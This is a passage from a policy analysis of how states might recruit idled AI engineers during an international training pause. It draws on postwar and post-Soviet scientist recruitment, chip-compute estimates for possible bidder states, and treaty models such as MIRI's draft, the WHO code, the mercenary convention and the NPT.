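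Those who went to the United States could build a career there. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech semiconductor physicist, joined an army laboratory in 1947, left for a better-paid job in industry in 1952 and later patented a technique important for integrated circuits. Of the first 16 recruits at that laboratory to gain permanent residence, 11 were still there about twenty years after arriving. But some Germans turned the Americans down because they wanted to rebuild research at home, and others returned after a few years.

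### Keeping scientists from rivals

Hiring a scientist also kept that person from working for a rival, which US officials called denial. Denial became their main aim as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. They compiled lists of people to keep out of Soviet hands. One list named Austrians, including Erwin Schrödinger and Lise Meitner, whose return to Austria "should be forestalled at all costs".

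Officials offered the listed scientists American jobs, reopened laboratories and extra rations to hold on to them. In the CIA's *German Scientists* (1950), an official called this effort "almost a complete failure" and blamed the lack of a firm policy and difficulties with immigration rules. Restrictions on bringing families were part of the problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SWNCC 257 File* records a 1946 proposal to let Paperclip recruits bring their families and to allow up to 1,000 recruits in the United States at a time. Britain banned recruits from bringing their wives and families, and in June 1946 its Chiefs of Staff urgently wanted evidence about the ban, according to the Intelligence Division's *Enticement of German Scientists and Technicians by the Russians* (1946).

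The United States relaxed its immigration controls, but this didn't always help it recruit scientists. Schintlmeister, a scientist working on the Soviet nuclear programme, soon appeared in the American zone to recruit colleagues. US officials wanted to keep him but could not make him a firm job offer. They considered kidnapping him instead, but he went back to the Soviet Union.

The CIA official probably judged the job offers too harshly. His main evidence was the number of German nuclear scientists in the Soviet Union, but Soviet forces had collected several of them very early. Manfred von Ardenne, for example, had offered his services to the Americans, but the Red Army reached Berlin first, so no American salary would have made a difference.

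The case of Professor Scheuer, a vitamin researcher from Jena, is better evidence that scientists would leave if they had no work. US forces took him west in 1945 with the promise of an institute, but held him in a camp for more than a year. He, his wife and their two children then lived in nine square metres in Göttingen, where he also had to work. The CIA (1948) reported that he eventually moved to the Soviet zone with all his assistants and received a fully equipped institute there. He was still not pro-Russian, but felt that at his age having work mattered more than whom he worked for. The agency knew of similar cases, and noted that nothing prevented the roughly 200 leading scientists on a denial list in the American zone from moving to the Soviet zone too.

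Other countries were recruiting too. Willy Messerschmitt, the aircraft designer, went to India in January 1950 to advise on a new fighter, according to the US Air Force's *German Scientists* (1950). A man acting for the Argentine government asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg to name nuclear physicists who might move there, and Heisenberg suggested two. One of them, Karl Wirtz, was keen on a free trip to Buenos Aires but didn't really want the job, so his interest would have misled a recruiter.

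The United States could refuse these scientists permission to travel, but they could walk into the French or Soviet zone. The agency that kept the denial lists warned that refusing permission for short visits might make a specialist more open to Soviet offers. It preferred to move scientists to friendly countries or keep them content in Germany.

Giving scientists work at home was another way to keep them. In a memo in the same CIA collection, an intelligence official argued that German nuclear scientists would be more useful rebuilding their country's science, and that foreign contracts would then lose much of their appeal. According to *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2017), Britain also moved from restricting German science towards rebuilding it as its fear of the Soviet Union grew. There were other motives too, and it is unclear how many scientists these changes persuaded to stay.

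### Egypt's rocket engineers

German rocket specialists still had few opportunities at home fifteen years after the war, partly because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make long-range missiles. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted missiles without depending on either side in the Cold War. Around 1960 his government began hiring German engineers to build rockets at a site called Factory 333. Several came from a single research institute in Stuttgart, and some had worked on the Nazi rocket programme.

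Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, began a campaign against the engineers in August 1962, using letter bombs and abduction. The campaign effectively ended in March 1963, when Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion demanded the resignation of Mossad's chief. Israel also pressured West Germany, whose officials helped some of the engineers find jobs at home. Most of the Germans had left Egypt by the mid-1960s.

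The threats, the diplomacy and the job offers overlapped, and the project was going badly because Egypt could not produce a reliable guidance system, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. An engineer who took a job in Munich might have gone for the salary, out of fear or because the rockets didn't work. Egypt is therefore weak evidence that job offers alone can bring specialists home, since engineers who stayed faced a failing project and the risk of a letter bomb.

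### The Soviet collapse and the ISTC

State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent between 1991 and 1994, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Foreign governments soon tried to recruit Russian weapons scientists. In late 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport as they prepared to fly to North Korea. Later in the decade, Iran reportedly offered former biological weapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, and a few accepted.

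Western governments made their counter-offer mainly through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up in 1992. It was based in Moscow and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research without leaving their institutes. Scientists proposed projects, the funding governments chose among them, and the centre paid the participants directly so that institute directors could not keep the money. By about 2008 the ISTC had committed roughly $800 million to projects involving some 70,000 scientists, or about $11,000 each in total. The United States, Canada and Sweden, and later the EU, funded a similar centre in Ukraine, established in 1993.

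Keeping scientists at their institutes also helped weapons institutes survive. A grant usually paid for only part of a scientist's time, and Western governments had little way of knowing what the scientist did with the rest. Some of the money may therefore have helped Russia keep its weapons teams together. A government might accept this if it worried more about North Korea than about Russia.

*Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Schweitzer had some interest in reaching this conclusion because he had been the ISTC's first executive director. Successful secret recruitment is also hard to count. But even if he missed many cases, far more scientists changed occupations than went to work for hostile states.

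The grants may not have been the reason. Russia could physically stop people from leaving, as the airport incident showed. Iran and North Korea were also unattractive places to take a family, and many scientists felt a duty to their country.

### What Western grants changed

The best evidence on the grants comes from a survey of more than 600 physicists, chemists and biologists at twenty Russian institutes. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports that about a fifth would consider working in a "rogue" state. Deborah Yarsike Ball said in a 2004 lecture at the Wilson Center that 21 per cent were likely to consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. Having worked on weapons made no difference, but older scientists, women and people who lived near Moscow were less willing.

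Half of the respondents had received a Western grant. Of these, 12 per cent would consider such a move, compared with 25 per cent of those who had never received one. These figures imply an average of 18.5 per cent, not 21. Missing answers or weighting may explain the difference.

Ball concluded that "the programs work", but the grants may not have caused the whole difference. Western funders chose whom to support and may have favoured scientists with contacts in Europe or the United States, who would have been less interested in going to North Korea anyway. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western grants, so the ability to win grants probably doesn't explain all of the gap. Comparing recipients with rejected applicants would be more convincing, but only 12 per cent of the sample, about 70 people, had been turned down, and Ball's figures combine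 them with people who had never applied.

The survey also left out the nuclear weapons laboratories that worried Western governments most, because Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. The US State Department funded the survey to evaluate its own programme. If respondents knew this, those living on Western grants had good reason not to mention an interest in North Korea.

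Saying you would consider a job is very different from taking it, so the 21 per cent does not predict how many would leave. The question still has some value, because people who refuse to consider an offer are unlikely to accept one.

If the grants caused the whole difference, they dissuaded 13 out of every 100 recipients, so a funder would have to support about eight scientists to dissuade one. If the $500,000 counter-offers in the earlier worked example had the same effect, they would cost about $3.8 million a year for each AI engineer dissuaded.

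### What carries over to AI

Pay is the biggest difference between these scientists and today's AI engineers. Western governments could influence Russian scientists with modest grants because their salaries had collapsed. OpenAI's average stock award for a single year is more than 130 times what the ISTC spent per scientist over its first decade and a half. The Germans of 1945 were poorer still. The physicist Heinz Barwich said he went to the Soviet Union because he had three small children, a fourth on the way and no job. Few AI engineers would be in that position during a pause, though those who lost their visas might feel some of that urgency.

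The wish for interesting work probably carries over better to AI engineers. Scheuer cared more about having an institute than about who ran it, and Mick describes other scientists who would work for any state that let them pursue their projects. Jobs doing demanding safety research would therefore be a better counter-offer than pay for doing nothing. The members of a pause agreement could fund this research jointly, as governments did with the ISTC's projects.

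Large rockets had no commercial use in the 1940s, so a rocket engineer who wanted to keep building them needed a government to fund the work. AI engineers have far better private alternatives. If Russian scientists mostly chose to become traders and handymen rather than move to Iran, that supports the view that most idled AI engineers would take other jobs at home. However, the Russians couldn't always choose freely, and a wealthy state with a pleasant climate and plenty of chips would be more attractive than Iran was.

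Skills can lose their value in both weapons science and AI, but at different speeds. The Soviet Union kept its German specialists away from current research, and their knowledge gradually went out of date. It then held leading scientists for another one to five years after their projects ended, because they knew too much about recent Soviet work. At the present pace, a year away from the frontier might make much of an AI engineer's knowledge obsolete, though it probably wouldn't during a pause. Egypt still wanted people with wartime rocket experience in 1960, because it was trying to catch up with older technology. A state trying to repeat the training runs of 2026 might likewise want engineers who had been out of practice for several years.

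Equipment limits what recruits can do in both weapons science and AI. Soviet officials could satisfy Scheuer with furniture, laboratory glass and 20 assistants, but a frontier AI team would need tens of thousands of chips. Egypt hired experienced rocket engineers and still could not build a working guidance system. Withholding equipment may also be easier than holding on to people, who in postwar Germany could walk across the zonal border. Hall describes how an Anglo-American team removed 1,200 tons of uranium ore, most of Germany's stock, from a mine in the future Soviet zone in April 1945. A coalition that controlled the supply of AI chips could limit what a foreign state achieved with its recruits, unless that state had already bought enough chips.

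## Which states would bid for idled engineers

The argument that some state would bid for idled AI engineers during a pause has four premises, and all four have to hold for the same state:

- It wants a frontier model of its own, or the prestige of having one.
- It has a large amount of compute that the pause does not control.
- It can pay.
- Enough engineers would go.

The argument needs only one such state. Suppose each of the four conditions had an even chance of holding for each of twelve states. Any particular state would then have about a 6 per cent chance of meeting all four, but the chance that at least one did would be 54 per cent. This calculation treats the states as independent, but nearly all of them get their chips from the same few companies, so an effective embargo would rule out most of them at once.

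### Doubts about each premise

A state can get most of the benefits of AI without training its own models. The best freely downloadable models are only some months behind the closed ones, and a pause would stop them from falling further behind. A government that wants AI for its hospitals or tax office would therefore have less reason to train its own model than it has today.

That argument has less force for a government that fears depending on others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a region that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. Prestige matters too. MBZUAI built a "fully sovereign" model even though free ones of similar quality already existed.

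The premise about compute is much easier to attack. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in its collection of analyses *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. It also found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, notes that a supercomputer's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai may belong to a company that must obey American law, including any American pause. The host government could seize the building, but it would probably lose technical support and the next shipment of chips.

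A determined government that controlled its data centres could quickly free up a lot of capacity for training by taking chips away from ordinary business customers. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI companies.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The team of 200 in the earlier worked example would cost $400 million a year, which any of the twelve governments discussed here could afford. Chips cost more, at about $3.1 billion for 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices, before buildings and electricity. For a democracy, the difficulty is mostly political. The UK's entire Sovereign AI fund is £500 million, and a minister who spent more than half of that every year on salaries for 200 foreigners would struggle to defend it in Parliament, while Abu Dhabi's rulers would face much less pressure to justify the spending.

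The engineers' other job options make it doubtful that a state would get the people it most needed, but not that it would try, since a few dozen acceptances might be enough.

### Twelve possible bidders

The four middle columns of this table are judgements about what each state would and could do if it stayed outside a pause that the United States had joined. Only the last column is data, taken from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which tracks people who publish AI research or file AI patents as they move between countries. The index gives 12-month averages of what appear to be monthly figures, so the table shows them multiplied by twelve.

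| State | Wants a frontier model (judgement) | Compute it could use (judgement) | Could pay (judgement) | Engineers would go (judgement) | Net arrivals of AI authors and inventors, 2025 (data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | strongly | a lot | easily | some, mostly emigrants | no figure available |
| UAE | strongly | some, if it kept control | easily | some | +31 |
| Saudi Arabia | strongly | little so far | yes | a few | +37 |
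| South Korea | strongly | some | yes | a few, mostly emigrants | −21 |
| India | fairly strongly | little so far | yes | some, mostly emigrants | −203 |
| France | strongly | little, but growing | with difficulty | some | +1 |
| UK | moderately | little | with difficulty | many | +62 |
| Canada | weakly | little | with difficulty | many | −85 |
| Japan | moderately | little | yes | a few | 0 |
| Singapore | weakly | little | easily | some | −31 |
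| Israel | moderately | little | yes | a few, mostly emigrants | −23 |
| Russia | strongly | little | yes | very few | no figure available |

The movements are tiny compared with the number of specialists in each country. The UAE, for example, had about 3,090 AI authors and inventors in 2025. Few of the people who moved can have been frontier AI engineers, so the data are evidence of a country's general appeal and little else.

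China comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It produced 30 notable AI models in 2025, against 50 from the United States and five from South Korea, by Stanford HAI's count. It also has a large stock of chips, many of them smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total, which implies a stock of roughly 2 million H100 equivalents. Replacing those chips would be much harder. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and its share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

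The evidence on whether engineers would go to China is mixed. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of Chinese researchers leaving, partly because China now has larger research budgets. Sheehan and Zhuang found that most Chinese AI researchers stayed at US institutions. Their finding is a better guide to AI because the exodus includes academics in every field, but their study ended in 2025 and might have missed a recent change.

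The UAE has the money and has already trained large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it alongside the United States as the most competitive countries for data centres, giving the most weight to how quickly a site can be up and running. The war with Iran has strained Gulf budgets but not reduced the region's ambitions, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*. The main doubt is whether the UAE would still control its chips after a dispute with the United States. The same doubt applies to Saudi Arabia, which has far fewer AI chips in use.

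South Korea could be the most capable non-party after China. It ranks third for notable models, and Europe 2031 lists two announced data-centre projects there, one of 3 gigawatts and one of 1 gigawatt. Two of the three companies that dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, which every advanced AI chip needs, are Korean. If South Korea stayed outside the pause, it could therefore help other non-parties get round a chip embargo. But it depends on the United States for its defence, so it would probably join.

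India may be an underrated bidder. It has about 50,000 AI authors and inventors, more than any country in the index except the United States, and loses more of them abroad than any other. Many Indian engineers in California hold temporary visas, so a return programme could find willing recruits soon after layoffs. India also has a record of refusing arms-control agreements it considers unfair, most famously the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Developers have announced 5 gigawatts of very large data centres there, but until these are running, India has little to offer an engineer who wants to train frontier models.

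The UK, Canada, France and Japan all have good researchers and close ties to Washington. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes the UK and Japan as marginal in AI supercomputing. France should do better, since Europe 2031 projects that it will own 37 per cent of Europe's AI compute by 2031, or nearly 8 gigawatts if developers build most of what they have announced. All four would probably join a pause led by the United States, and could then openly recruit people only for permitted work.

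Singapore has more AI specialists per person than anywhere except Switzerland, but it depends on trade and would risk a great deal by defying both the United States and China. Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it relies heavily on American support. Russia might well stay outside a pause and want a frontier model, but Western governments have restricted its access to advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and few engineers would choose to move to a country at war and under sanctions.

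### What the recruits would be for

States that join the agreement could lawfully hire idled engineers for permitted work, such as safety research, verification or narrow medical software. The UK is well placed to do this because its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, already employs people with similar skills. Such hiring would help the pause, since an engineer with an interesting job in London has less reason to consider a job in a state outside the agreement.

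A party could also hire the same engineers so that it has a team ready on the day the pause ends. Until then they would do permitted work, and MIRI's draft treaty would even let them stay in practice through its supervised training runs. Inspectors could check every run and still not know why the government had hired the team.

How useful a reserve would be depends on how the agreement ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the pause for two years or end it. Finke recognises that AI developers who expect a fixed limit to run out could use the remaining time to prepare. A reserve would therefore be more tempting in the fourth year than in the first.

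Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so other states would have time to respond with new chips. They would hardly have time to find 200 experienced engineers, move them and get them working together, so a state that already had a team would start well ahead. The MIRI draft would make a reserve of engineers much less valuable, because a state that withdraws has to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own large chip clusters.

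A state that has not joined the pause and wants to build a rival model needs engineers who will start training it at once. Only this kind of recruitment directly threatens the purpose of the pause.

### Who would stay outside

Finke assumes that China and NATO members sign, while some states with much weaker but "non-negligible" AI capabilities do not. This is deliberately pessimistic, since Finke thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably join under pressure from the signatories.

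Of the twelve states in the table, only China, the UK, Canada and France are assumed to be bound by the pause. Several of the other eight (the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel and Russia) would face strong pressure to follow Washington or Beijing. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India seem the most plausible independent bidders. Russia seems willing but poorly equipped.

A training pause is a long way from current policy. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that both leaders rejected the idea of a slowdown in September 2026. A fuller version of the article reports that a spokesman for China's foreign ministry described the American debate as "fear-mongering". By November, Xi was calling for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety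 cooperation*, 2026). The three scenarios below therefore assume that at least one government has changed its mind.

### The US and China join, and a Gulf state does not

Suppose the UAE stays outside the pause and keeps control of about 100,000 advanced chips at its new campus. If those chips performed like H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about seven hours. In 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 60 times the compute that MBZUAI used for the main training run of its K2-V2 model.

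The UAE would bid hard for engineers to build a rival model, and those engineers might make a very large difference. A team that has completed one training run can't safely assume its methods will work at 60 times the scale. People who had already trained models that large could spare the team several expensive failures. Even 30 of them might be enough if the rest of MBZUAI's staff learned quickly.

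The result changes if the American partners withdraw and the UAE is left with, say, 5,000 chips. Those chips could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, only three times K2-V2's training compute. MBZUAI's present staff could probably handle a run of that size, so recruits would add little to the run, though they might still find more efficient training methods.

The UAE seems to have little reason to choose this position, because it would be defying both the country that supplies its chips and the only other country that might supply them. A Gulf state might do it if it had already received its chips and doubted that the coalition would act. It could also stay outside at first to bargain for better terms, and a visible recruitment drive would give it more leverage.

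Such a hiring drive could damage the pause before anyone trained a model. According to Finke, a party would typically withdraw because a non-signatory that was far behind had acquired enough chips to train at the legal limit. News that this state had also hired 30 people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would make the threat look more urgent.

### A Western coalition pauses without China

China would be the main bidder, and companies such as Tencent would probably do most of the hiring. The work would be lawful there, and the government could add money, housing and protection from foreign prosecutors.

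Recruits would save China only a little time in catching up, because it is already close behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would draw level about six months into an American pause. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. Foreign engineers couldn't save China more time than that, and some of it would pass before they had settled in.

Idled engineers would be more valuable to China once it had caught up and was looking for improvements that no American company had made. Even then, the supply of chips would limit how many ideas they could test. The most useful recruits would be those who knew how to get more out of each chip, and Chinese engineers already have plenty of practice at that.

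China might also recruit engineers for reasons other than training models. An engineer from Anthropic could tell a Chinese company which unpublished methods had failed, so the company wouldn't have to try them. Coalition members would worry about this at least as much as about the engineer's future work.

Other states would be caught between two camps. The UAE already has to limit its AI ties with China in return for American chips, and during a pause it would have to give up more to get them. South Korea would matter even more, because foreign memory chips are among the things Huawei needs most. Losing South Korea's cooperation on memory would probably hurt the coalition more than losing a few hundred engineers.

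Recruitment would be a fairly small part of the coalition's problem. China spent the first half of 2026 catching up in AI and building its own international body for AI governance, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). A pause that left out China, the second-strongest developer, would be in trouble within a year even if no engineers emigrated.

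### Every state with large compute joins

Most bidding would be lawful. The UK, Canada, France and Singapore would compete for specialists in safety and verification, and their salaries would compare less badly with those of private companies than before the pause. The United States and China would each have a strong motive to keep their own engineers and monitor the other's. Either might also keep some engineers in reserve.

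Recruits could add a lot to the permitted work, such as working out how inspectors can tell whether a cluster is training a new model or running an old one. Engineers who have built training systems know how a cheat would disguise training as ordinary use.

Russia or a smaller non-party might offer jobs in restricted research. Without many chips, it could not use a large training team, but it could put a few researchers to work on better algorithms. This is a slower route to a rival model, but it is much harder to detect than a data centre.

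A party running a secret project would probably avoid foreign recruits. Each one could inform on it, and a senior engineer who disappears from San Francisco attracts attention. The United States and China each have enough engineers to staff such a project, so the main danger in this scenario is cheating with domestic engineers.

### Would non-parties overtake the pause?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a pause doesn't need every state to join, as long as the coalition behind it controls the supply of chips. This is its answer to critics who object that reckless states would take the lead while cautious ones stopped. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could deny everyone else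 access to these designs, factories and machines. Chips already owned outside the coalition would gradually break down or become obsolete.

The MIRI team would also let parties ban imports of AI services from non-parties, and would give states that joined access to supervised compute and help with the cost of monitoring. If a non-party still came close to superintelligence, the coalition could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to disabling or seizing the non-party's hardware.

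The proposal warns that non-party programmes would gain "disproportionate capability" if even a few frontier researchers joined them. One of its remedies is to pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would also force rival states to offer them more.

Chip controls weaken as better algorithms cut the compute required, recently by a factor of about three a year. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. The MIRI team concedes that research in countries outside the agreement could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage, but says this would take a country with little compute many years.

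Whether it takes four years or twenty-five depends on how fast a small group could improve its methods. Suppose the largest runs before the pause used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a non-party can manage 10²⁵, a fiftyfold gap. This table gives the time it would need to match the old frontier under different assumptions:

| Fall in compute required each year | Chips lost each year | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
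| Factor of 3 | none | about 4 years |
| Factor of 1.3 | none | about 15 years |
| Factor of 1.3 | 10% | about 25 years |
| Factor of 1.6, after hiring foreign engineers | 10% | about 11 years |

The threefold pace is probably too fast for a non-party, because it reflects the whole industry working with more chips every year. The slower rates are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how quickly an isolated team would progress. But they suggest that recruits would matter more in a long pause than in a short one. In the last two rows, hiring them brings the date forward by about 14 years, which would hardly matter in a five-year pause.

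A non-party could also start from a freely downloadable model, which would make the gap smaller than fiftyfold. This seems to be the biggest weakness in MIRI's answer, because export controls can't recall a model that people have already copied. The non-party would still need chips to improve the model or run it for many users.

Scher and colleagues say that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably undo a US–China agreement within a couple of years. The embargo accounts for most of the difference between that estimate and "many years", but chip controls have a poor record so far. An estimated 660,000 chips were smuggled into China while American export controls were in force. With China in the coalition, smugglers would lose their largest customer and inspectors would gain a powerful ally, but a small, rich state would need far fewer chips. The Gulf project described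 above would need only 100,000, about 15 per cent of what China obtained.

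## Whether a treaty could restrain state recruitment

A state outside a pause that had plenty of chips could gain a lot from 30 experienced engineers. The members of the pause would want to stop it from hiring them, and might also want to avoid bidding against one another. They could use four instruments:

| Instrument | What a state has to do | How others might detect a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the work | Stop prohibited research at home and not help with it elsewhere | Undeclared chips, whistleblowers, interviews with researchers |
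| Non-recruitment commitment | Not recruit a defined group of engineers from abroad | Recruiters' messages, complaints from the engineers or their home state |
| Duty to report hires | Declare every engineer in the group who takes a job there | Engineers who leave one country's records and never appear in another's |
| Pressure on non-parties | Withhold chips and, if necessary, impose sanctions or visa bans | Chips that turn up in a non-party, shipments that never reach their declared buyer |

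A state would break a non-recruitment commitment just by offering an engineer a job, even if the work itself were lawful. If the treaty banned only certain research, a state could hire 200 idled engineers without breaking any rule until they began that research.

A forbidden job offer is also hard to prove. An engineer who leaves Google DeepMind for a university in Abu Dhabi may have answered an advertisement, followed a spouse or been recruited by a minister's office.

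### What MIRI's draft covers

MIRI's draft treaty bans the work, lets inspectors monitor researchers' jobs and keeps chips from non-parties. It contains no non-recruitment commitment.

A division of the treaty body decides which restricted research to prohibit and which only to monitor. Article VIII bars parties from conducting prohibited research or assisting it, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" or supplying chips.

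This rule would close some of the routes that state employers use now. If the United States joined and the UAE did not, the US government would have to stop MBZUAI from doing prohibited research at its California laboratory. Scher and colleagues also wrote the rule to cover remote work. If the engineer, the employer and the chips were in three different countries, each country that had joined would be responsible for its own part.

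In a November 2025 post on non-parties, MIRI describes duties that "travel with people and organizations" and argues that researchers should still face the risk of arrest if they move abroad. Each party would therefore need a law that covers its citizens overseas. Such laws can affect where people work. In October 2022 the US government barred Americans without a licence from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some Chinese companies soon lost American staff. But a law covering only American citizens would not apply to a Chinese citizen who left OpenAI for Abu Dhabi.

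To check compliance, Article IX requires each party to set up an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalises violations. The draft also lists measures that international inspectors "could" use, including interviewing people who used to do restricted research, monitoring their employment status and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state could supervise. Interviewing 5,000 people once a year would mean about 20 interviews every working day, which seems manageable.

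Another version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have inspectors monitor researchers' "employment status and whereabouts". The addition of "whereabouts" matters a great deal, because employment records might show that an engineer resigned from Anthropic in March but not that they flew to Riyadh in April. Tracking whereabouts would also mean following the movements of thousands of people who had broken no law.

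Neither version requires a state to report its hires, though that requirement would be a small addition. If Canada reported hiring 12 engineers from American companies and US records suggested that 15 had moved there, inspectors would know which three people to ask about.

Inspectors could also learn about recruitment from people who turned it down. A state that needed to approach 300 engineers to hire 30 would create 270 possible informants before its project started. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies whistleblower programmes and interviews as especially useful ways to collect information from people. Scher suggests rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also use financial intelligence to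 look for hiring.

Article VI sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips to other parties, and a presumption of denial for sales to non-parties of AI chips or the equipment that makes them. Parties would also need permission to sell non-parties any other advanced chips. A non-party could still hire engineers, but restricting its access to chips would make each recruit less valuable, much as US conditions on chip exports already limit what Gulf states can offer.

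Chip controls limit large training runs much more than small experiments. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight chips cost about $250,000 in 2025, and the draft would not require anyone to declare so few. A dozen recruits could therefore keep looking for better algorithms in an ordinary office, although they would need far more chips to find out which ideas worked at scale.

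### Doctors, mercenaries and nuclear weapons

The closest existing promise not to recruit concerns doctors and nurses. In 2004 the World Health Organization's member states asked for a code on international recruitment, and they adopted one in 2010 after consultation (WHO, 2025). The voluntary code discourages "active recruitment" from developing countries with critical shortages of health workers, currently 55 of them (Center for Global Development, *Amendments to the Code Regulating Health Worker Mobility Were Adopted*). Richer countries may still recruit from these countries under an agreement between governments that includes help for the poorer country's health system.

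Early research found little sign that the WHO's code on health recruitment changed anything. Jennifer Edge and Steven Hoffman interviewed 42 people who dealt with health recruitment in Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States, and reported in 2013 that 93 per cent had seen no specific change in their work because of the code. A follow-up with Vivian Tam, four years after the code was adopted, found no significant effect on the arrival of foreign health workers. The UK already had its own code, so the WHO's may have had little to add there.

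Recruiting countries also have a strong reason to continue. A British parliamentary report estimated that the UK saved £14 billion in training costs by recruiting abroad, according to Global Health Partnerships, a charity that works on health staffing. The Center for Global Development says most destination countries can get the workers they need without investing anything in return.

The code has still hurt some of the people it covers. Governments often misread it as a complete ban, and trained nurses in Ghana who cannot find enough work at home are "effectively 'blocked'" from jobs abroad. Idled engineers could be in the same position if their own country had no work for them and every other member refused to hire them.

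In May 2026, member states revised the code for the first time in 16 years, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026). It now covers care workers and encourages recruiting countries to invest in the places their recruits come from. But it remains voluntary, and the United States did not attend the meeting, as Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* reported.

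The 1989 UN convention on mercenaries is much stricter. Its members may not recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries, and must treat recruiting them as a crime. But few states have joined. The convention took nearly twelve years to come into force, and the United Nations' status list for the *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* names 37 parties. Côte d'Ivoire joined in 2025, according to a later United Nations notice. No permanent member of the Security Council has joined. Of the twelve states considered earlier as possible bidders for AI engineers, only Saudi Arabia is a party.

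The convention also shows how hard it is to define whom states may not recruit. Its main definition of a mercenary includes a promise of pay "substantially in excess" of what similar soldiers earn. Cuba objected that any payment should be enough. An AI agreement that relied on pay would have the same weakness, because a government could offer a modest salary and a free house. A better test would be whether someone had worked on a training run above a certain size, which company records could confirm.

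Colombia's experience suggests that private recruiters would be another problem. It passed a law to ratify the convention in March 2026, after foreign recruiters had drawn more than 10,000 Colombians into wars abroad, often through deceptive online offers, according to RUSI, a British defence think tank. MercoPress (2026) reported that UN experts had found the regulator of about 1,300 private security companies short of money and staff. It is too early to judge the law, but a government that struggles to supervise security companies would also struggle to supervise headhunters on LinkedIn.

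The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has almost universal membership, but it covers people only indirectly. Article I forbids states with nuclear weapons to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make them. MIRI's draft uses the similar phrase "assist, encourage, or share". Adding "induce" to the draft would not bar recruitment, because the word in the nuclear treaty refers to inducing a state to build weapons, not inducing a scientist to move. An AI agreement would have to say explicitly that no party may induce an engineer to leave home for restricted research.

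Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "seek or receive any assistance" in making them, and hiring a foreign bomb designer would probably break that promise. But the treaty does not bind states that haven't joined. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment, and in 1975 he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which has never joined. The treaty relies mainly on controlling nuclear material and inspecting how states use it, and MIRI's draft AI treaty takes the same approach to chips.

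### The Silicon Valley no-poaching pacts

Several American technology companies had private non-recruitment agreements in the 2000s. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing in pairs not to cold-call one another's employees. An Apple engineer could still apply to Google, but people with good jobs often don't apply for others, so a recruiter's call may be how they learn what they could earn elsewhere.

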